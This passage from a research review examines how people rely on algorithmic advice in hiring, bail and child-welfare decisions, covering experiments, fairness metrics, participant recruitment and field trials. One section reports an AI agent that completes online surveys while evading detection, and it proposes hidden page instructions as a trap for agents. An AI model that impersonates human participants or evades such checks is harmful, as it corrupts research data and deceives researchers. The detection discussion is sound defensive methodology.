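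To match qualifications, the researchers had 40 people rate eight work histories for each occupation and kept the four with the most similar ratings. Each history received only about five ratings. The remaining differences were small for 12 of the occupations but large for home health aides.

Participants had four minutes per job. They first chose without AI, then made three more choices with the AI's recommendations shown as a green tick or a red cross beside each candidate. In one round, the AI recommended one White and one non-White candidate. In another, it was moderately biased, and in the third it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers based the moderate bias on simulations with three real language models, which had favoured White men in at least 73% of tests. For some participants, they reversed this bias to favour the other group to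 the same degree.

The table shows how often the AI favoured White candidates and how often people did so, by choosing two White candidates and one other.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| One from each group | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
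| Always favour White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderately favour non-White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Always favour non-White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

*The figures for people are estimates from the study's regression model.*

People's choices followed the AI closely in both directions. The 90.4% estimate implies selection rates of about 95% for White candidates and 55% for non-White candidates, a ratio of 0.58. Participants did not reject 90% of the non-White candidates, because anyone who chose both recommended White candidates and avoided the unqualified one had to choose a non-White candidate as the third. The disparity is still large, and the ratio is close to the lowest the task allows.

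Wilson and colleagues conclude that, without AI, people chose evenly between White and non-White candidates. This is clear for high-status jobs, but for low-status jobs participants probably leaned slightly towards non-White candidates. They chose White candidates 41.4% of the time, and the published coefficients give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 48%.

The round without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the difference between it and the later rounds. This is a minor problem for the main finding, because the researchers randomly assigned the direction of the bias, and participants who saw opposite biases at the same stage made opposite choices. The balanced recommendations, which also came later, didn't produce a clear preference.

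The researchers excluded trials in which someone chose the unqualified candidate. They dropped another 429 after discovering that the first wave of participants had seen the wrong proportions of balanced and moderately biased recommendations. Together, these exclusions removed a third of the data, leaving 1,526 of the original 2,300 trials. The second exclusion corrected the researchers' own mistake and didn't depend on participants' choices, so it probably didn't favour any result, but it did leave fewer data on moderate bias.

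A larger limitation is that following the AI was never a mistake in any single round. The four qualified candidates were meant to be equally good and participants had to leave one out, so it was reasonable to use the AI's recommendation to break the tie. Participants also saw each kind of bias only once, and seeing two White men recommended from five candidates is hardly proof that an algorithm is biased. The experiment provides strong evidence that biased advice can produce biased outcomes, but it doesn't show whether people would choose a weaker candidate because the AI favoured his race, or how they would use a ranking.

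Thinking poorly of the AI's recommendations only partly protected participants from their influence. For high-status jobs, participants who called the recommendations poor were still about 45% less likely to favour White candidates when the AI always favoured the other group. Before choosing, half the participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to measure unconscious associations. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test made people up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and people's scores on the test didn't predict their choices.

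People do not always follow advice about ethnicity. *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management* describes a German hiring experiment in which participants without AI advice chose many foreign candidates, while those who received recommendations tended to choose fewer. Participants were less likely to select a foreign candidate if the AI had recommended them. The researchers suggest algorithm aversion as the reason.

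### Professionals with a fair and a discriminatory AI

The largest experiment with professionals comes from the European Commission's research service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with a "fair" or "generic" AI.

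The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier done two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The human resources professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums, and the bankers earned more if the applicant they chose had repaid more.

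The generic AI used gender and nationality to predict performance, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The fair AI left out both attributes but still used age, which is also a protected attribute, and income, which can be a proxy for gender. Unlike Wilson and colleagues, these researchers concealed nothing from participants, telling them that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate and that relying on the fair AI would not. Participants also saw how each of an applicant's characteristics contributed to the grade.

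The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. In terms of pay, they under-relied on both versions, since most would have earned significantly more by always following the version they had.

Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, they favoured men. The generic AI also put Italian applicants at a disadvantage. The warning about discrimination evidently didn't cancel out the generic AI's advice, but no group used the generic AI without the warning, so we can't tell whether the warning helped.

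Participants had stated their preferences about gender, nationality and other characteristics before they began. These preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups. This is evidence against the worry that people use an AI's advice as cover for discrimination they already favour. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards put their company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

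### Earlier experiments on gender

In an earlier experiment by Sühr and colleagues, 1,079 participants saw ranked lists of ten TaskRabbit candidates, three of them women, and chose four people from each list. TaskRabbit's order placed most of the women in the bottom half. The fair ranking moved the three women up to second, fourth and sixth place.

| Job | TaskRabbit's ranking: women / men | Fair ranking: women / men |
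|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 31% / 44% | 38% / 41% |
| Event staffing | 40% / 40% | 43% / 39% |
| Shopping | 38% / 41% | 44% / 38% |

For moving assistance, the fair ranking raised the ratio of women's to men's selection rates from 0.71 to 0.93. For the other two jobs, where the rates had been nearly equal, it made women's slightly higher. The fair ranking helped women most in the candidate set where their records resembled the men's, and less in one where the men had completed far more tasks.

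The researchers then swapped the gender labels, so that three men and seven women had the same records and places as before. For moving assistance, participants chose an average of 1.06 of the three minority candidates when they were women and 1.16 when they were men. For event staffing, the averages were 1.24 and 1.06. Only gender and the matching first names had changed, so participants seem to have had modest preferences that fitted the stereotype of each job. The researchers had no independent measure of who would do the work best, so they could tell who benefited from a ranking but not whether participants were right to follow it.

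In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng and colleagues used a task with right answers. Participants saw eight biographies and chose the four people who worked in a given occupation. The other four had a similar occupation, such as physician instead of surgeon. The right and wrong answers each included equal numbers of women and men, so anyone who chose perfectly would have chosen two women and two men.

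Participants worked alone or with recommendations made by a neural network, by a simpler model that counts words, or at random. The researchers measured the share of correct people chosen, separately for women and men.

| | Correct surgeons chosen | Women's rate minus men's | Wrong recommendations matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61% | −6 points | – |
| With random picks | 61% | −13 points | 56% |
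| With the neural network | 68% | −3 points | 65% |
| With the word-counting model | 74% | −16 points | 81% |

Participants did best with the word-counting model, but they also matched more of its mistakes and chose female surgeons less often than male ones. Peng and colleagues conclude that this model increased participants' bias and that the neural network reduced it. They suggest that people followed the simpler model because its reasoning was easier to understand, although participants saw only its recommendations.

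The conclusion about bias needs some caution because some of the differences between the models may be due to chance. Random picks also came with a significant gender gap of 13 points, even though random advice has no consistent preference for men to pass on. Peng and colleagues' results also show significant gender gaps for the neural network in three of the six occupations, although they describe it as unbiased. It is a firmer finding that people did better with either model than alone, but worse than the model itself, because this held for every occupation.

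### When equal selection and appropriate reliance conflict

Equal selection rates and appropriate reliance are different goals, so the selection-rate ratio is not a simple test of whether people have corrected a biased algorithm. For example, a recruiter might have to shortlist four candidates from a group of four women and four men, when exactly four of the eight are qualified.

| Who is qualified | Who the recruiter shortlists | Selection-rate ratio | Qualified people shortlisted |
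|---|---|---|---|
| Two women, two men | The four qualified people | 1 | 4 |
| Two women, two men | The two unqualified women and the two qualified men | 1 | 2 |
| One woman, three men | The four qualified people | 0.33 | 4 |
| One woman, three men | The qualified woman, one other woman and two qualified men | 1 | 3 |

In the second row, the recruiter has chosen the least qualified women, perhaps because the algorithm ranked them first, but the ratio of selection rates is still perfect. Equal rates can therefore hide over-reliance on the algorithm. They can also hide prejudice, if the recruiter picks two women to fill a quota without reading their CVs.

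The goals conflict in the last two rows, where the qualified candidates are mostly men. A recruiter who follows a sound ranking gets a ratio of 0.33. One who equalises the rates has to reject a qualified man whom the algorithm ranked correctly, which counts as under-reliance. Balancing gender across quality levels removes this conflict, because perfect choices then produce equal rates. Real applicant pools are seldom balanced, so an experiment with only balanced pools can't show how recruiters would handle the conflict.

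The grades a researcher uses as the standard of quality may be unfair. If judges marked candidates down for a foreign employer or an unfamiliar job title, participants who agree with the grades score well by repeating the judges' prejudice. If participants with excellent reliance scores have a low selection-rate ratio, the researcher has good reason to re-examine the grades.

Accuracy and fairness can also conflict when the standard is sound. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, the generic AI's predictions were wrong about 8% to 9% of the time in cross-validation, and the fair AI's about 16%. A participant who overrode the generic AI because it had penalised a woman for her gender might have lost money. A measure based only on performance would count that as under-reliance, yet an employer may be legally required to do the same. One solution is to grade candidates only on qualifications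 that an employer may lawfully consider. An algorithm that ranks a woman lower because of her gender is then wrong by definition, and a participant who restores her rank is scored as correct.

Researchers can plant errors in a ranking to measure reliance separately for each group. Suppose a flawed ranking pushes ten strong women and ten strong men out of the top places, and participants restore four of the women and seven of the men. They have corrected 11 of the 20 errors overall, but 40% of those that hurt women and 70% of those that hurt men.

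## Recruiting participants and checking results in real workplaces

By counting the errors people correct, researchers learn about their participants, most of whom don't make such decisions for a living. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers (people who do short paid tasks online). About half of the studies acknowledged this as a limitation.

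The experiments had about 309 participants on average, with a standard deviation of 274. This wide spread suggests that a few large studies raise the average and the typical study is smaller. Even 309 participants are far too few to detect a modest change in discernment unless each makes many decisions.

### Crowd workers, students and professionals

| | Crowd workers | Students | Professionals |
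|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | Low | Low, sometimes only course credit | High |
| Realistic sample | Hundreds, within days | Dozens to hundreds | Dozens, or hundreds with a large budget |
| Skill at the task | Mostly untrained | Untrained, but used to reading carefully | Trained, with habits from their own workplace |
| Main motive | Pay for time spent | Credit, pay or curiosity | Pay, professional interest or a favour |

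Professionals are hard to reach. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) messaged 560 people on LinkedIn who worked in recruitment or ran small businesses. Forty-one expressed interest, and 19 took part in hour-long interviews for $50 each. With the same response rate and payment, a study of 300 recruiters would need almost 9,000 messages and $15,000. A 20-minute online task might attract more people, and the European Commission's experiment with 1,411 professionals shows that a well-funded organisation can recruit a large sample.

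Whether professionals are worth the expense depends on the planted errors. Crowd workers may be adequate if the errors are obvious to anyone who opens the CV, but they are less suitable if spotting an error requires knowing which of two certificates employers value. Professionals don't necessarily rely on algorithms more appropriately. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the more experienced recruiters overrode the perfect algorithm too often.

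Crowd workers and recruiters also have different motives. A crowd worker earns more per hour by finishing quickly, so they may copy the algorithm if that is the fastest way to finish, and this could look like over-reliance. A recruiter may copy it because they know a manager will ask about every departure from the list.

### Checking that a recruiter is a recruiter

Some people lie about who they are to get into paid studies. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found networks of people exchanging tips on how to get into surveys. Some bought and sold worker accounts on MTurk, Amazon's crowd-work platform.

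Lying about one's occupation to join a study is most a problem when the occupation is rare. Suppose 2% of a platform's 10,000 members are recruiters, and 3% of the others would claim to be recruiters to qualify for a study. A simple screening question would admit 200 real recruiters and 294 impostors.

Researchers can make lying harder by asking people to pick their occupation from a long list, without revealing which answer qualifies. They can also compare that answer with what the person told the platform months earlier, and ask for a work email address or a professional profile. A question about everyday recruiting work used to be a useful check, but a chatbot can now answer it. A short video call is more reliable, though it takes time and puts some people off. Surati and colleagues started from companies that were advertising jobs and looked for the people involved in hiring there, which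 is slower than posting an open invitation but makes it harder for impostors to take part.

Whichever checks researchers use, they should store names and employers separately from the answers. Recruiters may not admit to following an algorithm blindly if they think their employer could find out. Three of the people Surati and colleagues interviewed withheld details of their work because of company policy.

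### Pay, bonuses and stakes

Participants usually get a fixed payment and sometimes a bonus for correct decisions. The fixed payment should cover the time a careful person needs, because otherwise participants have a financial reason to rush. The bonus should reward a correct final decision and never agreement with the algorithm. Participants also learn from the bonus rules which mistakes matter. If missing a strong candidate and inviting a weak one reduce the bonus equally, participants have no reason to guard against one mistake more than the other, although an employer might care much more about one of them.

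*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested whether larger consequences improve people's reliance on AI advice. Sixty people recruited through Prolific diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of imaginary creatures. They judged 40 pictures alone, then judged them again in a different order with advice from an AI that was right about 28 of them.

In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and participants could earn a bonus of £1.50, which shrank if their accuracy fell below 75% and disappeared at 60%. In the raised-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50, but it shrank if accuracy fell below 90% and disappeared at 75%. Participants in both groups eventually received the full £4.50.

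With AI advice, the raised-stakes group took longer over each decision than the low-stakes group but was no more accurate, and it gave significantly more wrong answers when the AI was wrong. Its median RSR was lower (0.33 compared with 0.42), but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). RAIR did not clearly differ between the groups. In the maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, a larger bonus reduced over-reliance.

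In Johnson's low-stakes group, each standard deviation of extra deliberation time roughly tripled the odds that someone would keep a right answer when the AI disagreed. In the raised-stakes group, extra time made almost no difference (the odds ratio is 3.09 × 0.32, or about 1). Johnson concludes that people facing raised stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but the published coefficients show only that longer deliberation didn't help them.

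The bonus scheme may also have given participants who expected to do about as well as the AI less reason to try when the stakes were supposedly higher. If the bonus shrank evenly, someone in the low-stakes group with 28 correct answers would earn 25p for one more, while someone in the raised-stakes group with the same score would earn nothing for it, because that group's bonus started only above 30. Both groups also rated the importance of the diagnoses at a median of 5 out of 5, so it isn't clear that the treatment changed how much people cared.

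### Attention checks and exclusions

An attention check is a question or task that anyone who reads it will pass, such as an instruction to select "strongly disagree". In a hiring experiment, it can be an extra job with one obviously suitable candidate. Researchers also look for participants who finish implausibly fast or give every candidate the same rating.

Removing careless people can make a treatment appear to have an effect when it has none, if the treatment influences who gets removed. Suppose 100 people see a ranking with an explanation and 100 see it without one. In each group, 60 careful people follow wrong advice 30% of the time and 40 careless people follow it 80% of the time. The explanation doesn't change how anyone uses the ranking, but it is long and dull, so more of the careless people in that group skim the rest of the task and fail a check at the end. Removing everyone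 who fails then makes the explanation appear to reduce how often people follow wrong advice.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Careless people who fail the check | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Wrong advice followed, everyone included | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong advice followed, after exclusions | 47% | 37% |

The useless explanation now appears to reduce over-reliance by about 10 percentage points. Giving both groups the same check doesn't prevent this, because the groups that random assignment made comparable are no longer comparable after the exclusions.

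Something like this may have happened in Johnson's experiment. Johnson excluded seven people for low engagement and one for corrupted data, which left 24 people in the low-stakes group and 28 in the raised-stakes group. If the groups started with 30 each, the low-stakes group lost six people and the raised-stakes group lost two. Low stakes may have made more people careless, and removing them would make the low-stakes group look unusually good at resisting wrong advice.

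The simplest solution is to put the check before random assignment, since a treatment can't affect answers people gave before receiving it. The main analysis should include everyone who was assigned to a condition, and researchers can report a second analysis without the people who failed later checks. They should also report the number of exclusions in each condition.

### AI agents among the participants

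Researchers who use attention checks assume that sensible answers come from a person who is paying attention. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that completes online surveys by itself. In his abstract, reproduced in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human. The Association for Psychological Science reports that the agent's answers were indistinguishable from a person's and that it evaded detection.

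This shows what an agent can do, but not how many agents are taking part in studies. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger and confuse separate risks. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (April 2026) reported on a study that found little sign of chatbots in survey data so far. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher who wasn't involved, called the analysis rigorous but said that organised fraud by humans, sometimes using language models, was a broader problem.

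Prolific sells access to online participants, and its employee Andrew Gordon co-wrote both the reply and the study. Their findings are therefore not independent of each other, and Prolific has a commercial interest in them, though this doesn't make them wrong. A finding that agents have not arrived "yet" can also go out of date within months.

In a reliance experiment, an AI agent's data would show whether one AI agrees with another. Suppose a warning makes people catch 20 percentage points more planted errors, but 10% of the participants are agents whose behavior it doesn't change. The measured effect would then be 18 points. Stricter attention checks could shrink it further. If 900 people and 100 agents take part, and a difficult check removes 180 people and no agents, the agents' share rises from 10% to about 12%.

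A human participant who pastes the CVs into a chatbot gets a second source of advice that the researcher doesn't know about, and may catch a planted error without exercising any judgement.

Researchers can defend against both problems in several ways:

- Verify identity with an official document or a live video check. This stops most fake accounts, but not a real person who hands the task to an agent.
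- Record pasted text, typing rhythm and mouse movements. Agents can learn to imitate these, and participants have to consent to the recording.
- Put instructions on the page that software can read but people can't see. A participant who follows them is probably using an agent, although a well-designed agent may ignore them, and screen readers for blind participants may read them aloud.
- Run part of the study in a supervised room and compare the results with the online sample.

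Supervision is the strongest of these because someone can see who is making the decisions and what help they use. It is also the most expensive, so supervising a random subset of participants is a sensible compromise. If their results differ greatly from the rest, that is a reason to distrust the online data.

### Gender parity at Jobindex

Data from real workplaces avoid most of these problems, because recruiters make these decisions as part of their job. Kaya and Bogers's *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* analyses 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from the CV database. Recruiters looked at this list for 37,070 vacancies and skipped it for the other 21,695. They contacted about 23 candidates per vacancy and more than 1.3 million in total.

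The study measures gender parity as women's selection rate divided by men's, so a ratio below 1 means women were less likely to be selected.

| Candidates | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.854 |
| – of these, chosen from the list | 0.791 |
| – of these, found in later searches | 0.876 |

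The first row shows what would have happened if the company had automatically contacted the people at the top of the list, in the same number as the recruiter actually contacted. Recruiters who used the list chose a more balanced group from it than the algorithm's top-ranked people, and a still more balanced group when they went on to search by hand.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that humans and AI together produce the fairest results. The difference between recruiters who looked at the list and those who skipped it is small (0.041). The paper's text mistakenly gives it as 0.063, which is the gap between the later searches and the recruiters who skipped the list.

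Recruiters chose when to look at the algorithm's list, so the two sets of vacancies may also have differed from the start. The algorithm's results suggest that they did. Its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters looked and 0.699 for all vacancies, so the ratio must have been roughly 0.68 where they didn't look. That gap of about 0.03 existed before recruiters chose any candidates, and it is most of the 0.041 that the study attributes to combining humans and AI.

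Women's rate was 0.59 times men's among electricians and 2.43 times men's among medical secretaries, so even a modest difference in the mix of jobs could change the overall ratio. Differences between individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation.

The comparison with the AI alone is more reliable, because it can use the same vacancies. Where recruiters looked at the list, the ratio rose from 0.710 for the top recommendations to 0.791 for the candidates they chose from it. The recruiters couldn't see names, photographs or gender, so they can't simply have been filling a quota, although CVs may contain other clues. The researchers inferred many candidates' gender from first names.

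None of this shows whether recruiters relied on the list appropriately, because the ratio compares all available CVs regardless of the candidates' qualifications, and Jobindex doesn't learn who gets hired. Jobindex, which employs Kaya, could determine the list's causal effect by hiding it for a randomly chosen half of vacancies.

### Outcomes known only for the people chosen

Even an employer who tracks performance doesn't find out how rejected applicants would have done, which is known as the selective labels problem. The employer can therefore use its records to identify some of a recruiter's bad hires, but not the good candidates the recruiter turned away.

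Judges face the same problem when they decide whether to release someone before trial. A mistake is visible if the judge releases a person who then commits a crime, but not if the judge demands cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

Randomising access to an algorithm solves part of this problem. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports on a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. This tool scores an arrested person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff gave the judge the assessment when the case number was even and withheld it when the number was odd. The early data cover the first hearings of 1,891 people.

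| | Judge without the assessment | Judge with the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, new crime | 211 | 202 |
| Released without cash bail, no new crime | 494 | 503 |
| Cash bail required | 238 | 243 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

The judge released about 75% of people without cash bail in both groups. To compare how many mistakes the judge made, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, define two kinds of error. A wrong release is followed by a new crime, and the table shows how many there were. Wrong bail goes to someone who would have committed no crime if released. Nobody can count these cases directly, but

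wrong bail = everyone who would commit no crime if released − those who were released and committed no crime

The first quantity on the right is unknown. But because the case number decided who got the assessment, it should be the same share of both groups, apart from chance. It therefore cancels when the researcher subtracts one group's error rate from the other's:

difference in error rates = (202/948 − 503/948) − (211/943 − 494/943) ≈ −0.017

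So the judge's error rate was about 1.7 percentage points lower with the assessment, with a margin of error of about 7 points. This matches Ben-Michael and colleagues' conclusion that the tool didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions. The method works only if the assessment affects people solely through the judge's decision, so the arrested person mustn't know whether the judge saw it. It also gives only the difference between the two error rates, because each rate alone still includes the unknown quantity.

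When the judge did not see the tool's recommendation, the judge's decision still matched it in about 70% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. When the two disagreed, the tool usually recommended a harsher decision than the judge made, and Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that automatically following the tool would have led to more unnecessary bail.

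One limitation is that the trial seems to have involved only one judge. That judge saw the assessment in half the cases and may have learned from it how to judge the others, which would make the two groups of cases more alike.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from a later trial of the same tool in Utah, where judges worked only from written files. Unlike in the earlier trial, these judges started out stricter than the tool. When it recommended release without cash bail, judges who couldn't see its advice required cash bail anyway about 80% of the time, compared with about 72% for judges who could see it. The tool made judges more lenient, but they still rejected most of its advice to release.

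Whether that was an improvement depends on how much weight one gives to preventing a crime compared with avoiding unnecessary bail. The researchers tried many weights. Judges did better with the tool under some of them and better without it under others, and the rest gave no clear answer. Researchers can avoid this problem in a laboratory experiment by defining the right answer in advance, which they can't do in a real court.

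### Child-welfare staff and wrong scores

Researchers can't deliberately give judges or social workers wrong scores about real people, but a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a similar situation by accident. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. Above a certain risk, the software recommends an investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline. After the county introduced the tool in 2016, the fault made some of its input data wrong, so staff sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced.

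De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores afterwards. Staff investigated 66% of all cases marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. The difference was larger when the fault had made a score too low. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

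De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff could often recognise wrong scores and override them. To judge a score, staff had the details of the call and could look up the family's records in a separate system. Their decisions had moved closer to the tool's scores once it was in use, so they weren't ignoring it.

But the pattern could have arisen without anyone noticing an error. Cases whose scores should have been higher usually have more worrying records, so staff who read the records and ignored the score would also investigate those cases more often. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what staff would have done with the same case if its score had been correct. They can't learn this from the data because the fault wasn't random. "Wrong" here also means different from the model's intended score, which may itself have been a poor guide to the child's safety.

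*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial involving 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of social workers could see an algorithmic score for some households, chosen at random. Children in those households had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other households. The teams investigated about the same share of cases as before and didn't simply pick those with the highest scores.

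Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state, so they could see what happened to children whether or not anyone had investigated. This avoids the selective labels problem for the outcome they measured. The statistical evidence is weaker than the 21% suggests. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six in advance but hadn't specified how they would combine them.

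*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports an experiment in Northampton County that randomised 4,752 referrals. Supervisors who had a score directed more services and foster-care placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Staff in the two counties used their scores differently, but children seem to have benefited in both.

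All these studies of courts and child welfare concern scores for individual cases, or recommendations based on them, and not ranked lists.

### A randomised trial in hiring

Employers can also run randomised experiments. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior programming job to one of two routes. In the first, recruiters used CVs and an automatic CV score to choose who reached the final interview. In the second, an AI interviewed applicants first, and recruiters used its reports to choose. The final interviewers didn't know which route a candidate had taken, so their opinion of AI couldn't influence their assessment.

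Of the candidates from the AI interview route, 54% passed the final interview, compared with 34% from the CV route. Although a huge number of people applied, only 35 from each route were due to reach that stage, so the difference amounts to about seven people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −4 to 44 percentage points. Two of the four authors also work for micro1, the company that makes the AI interviewer.

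The trial compares two whole selection processes, and many applicants dropped out when asked to talk to an AI, so it can't show whether recruiters used the AI's reports well. A trial of reliance would give recruiters the same applicants and information, and randomise only whether they see the ranking. To learn about candidates the ranking undervalues, the employer could also interview a few people chosen at random from the lower half of the list.

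### Control and realism

Laboratory researchers can tell which departures from a recommendation were mistakes because they graded the candidates and planted the errors, whereas nobody can tell which of the judge's individual departures were mistakes in the Wisconsin trial. Researchers in a laboratory can also show the same candidates in a sound and a flawed ranking, hold the explanation constant, or change the display order without changing the scores. Most questions about why people rely on an algorithm require this much control.

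A laboratory experiment can't reproduce years of experience with a tool, advice from colleagues or a limit on how many cases an agency can handle. In Allegheny County, staff investigated about 45% of cases both before and after the county introduced its algorithmic tool, probably because they were already investigating as many as they could. The tool could therefore change which families they visited, but hardly how many. Participants who judge each case separately don't have to pass over one family to investigate another.

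A laboratory task also usually starts after the job description and the list are ready. The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed believed they had the final say, yet some used generative AI to define the job's requirements or write the criteria for judging interviews. AI can influence whom a recruiter prefers before any ranking exists, and an experiment that supplies fixed requirements will miss this influence.

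Field trials measure the effect of access to a tool under real working conditions, which an employer or court needs to know when deciding whether to buy it. They are less useful for explaining a disappointing result. If access to a ranking doesn't improve hiring, recruiters may have ignored good advice, followed bad advice or done both equally, and each would need a different remedy.

An employer could combine the two methods in one workplace. It could take vacancies it has already filled, so that no applicant is harmed, and have independent judges grade the applicants. Its recruiters would then shortlist from rankings in the software they normally use, some sound and some with planted errors. For new vacancies, the employer would decide at random when recruiters see the real ranking. If the recruiters who caught the most planted errors also gained the most from the real ranking, the test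 would measure a skill that matters at work. If they didn't, catching planted errors would be a poor reason to trust those recruiters to oversee the tool.
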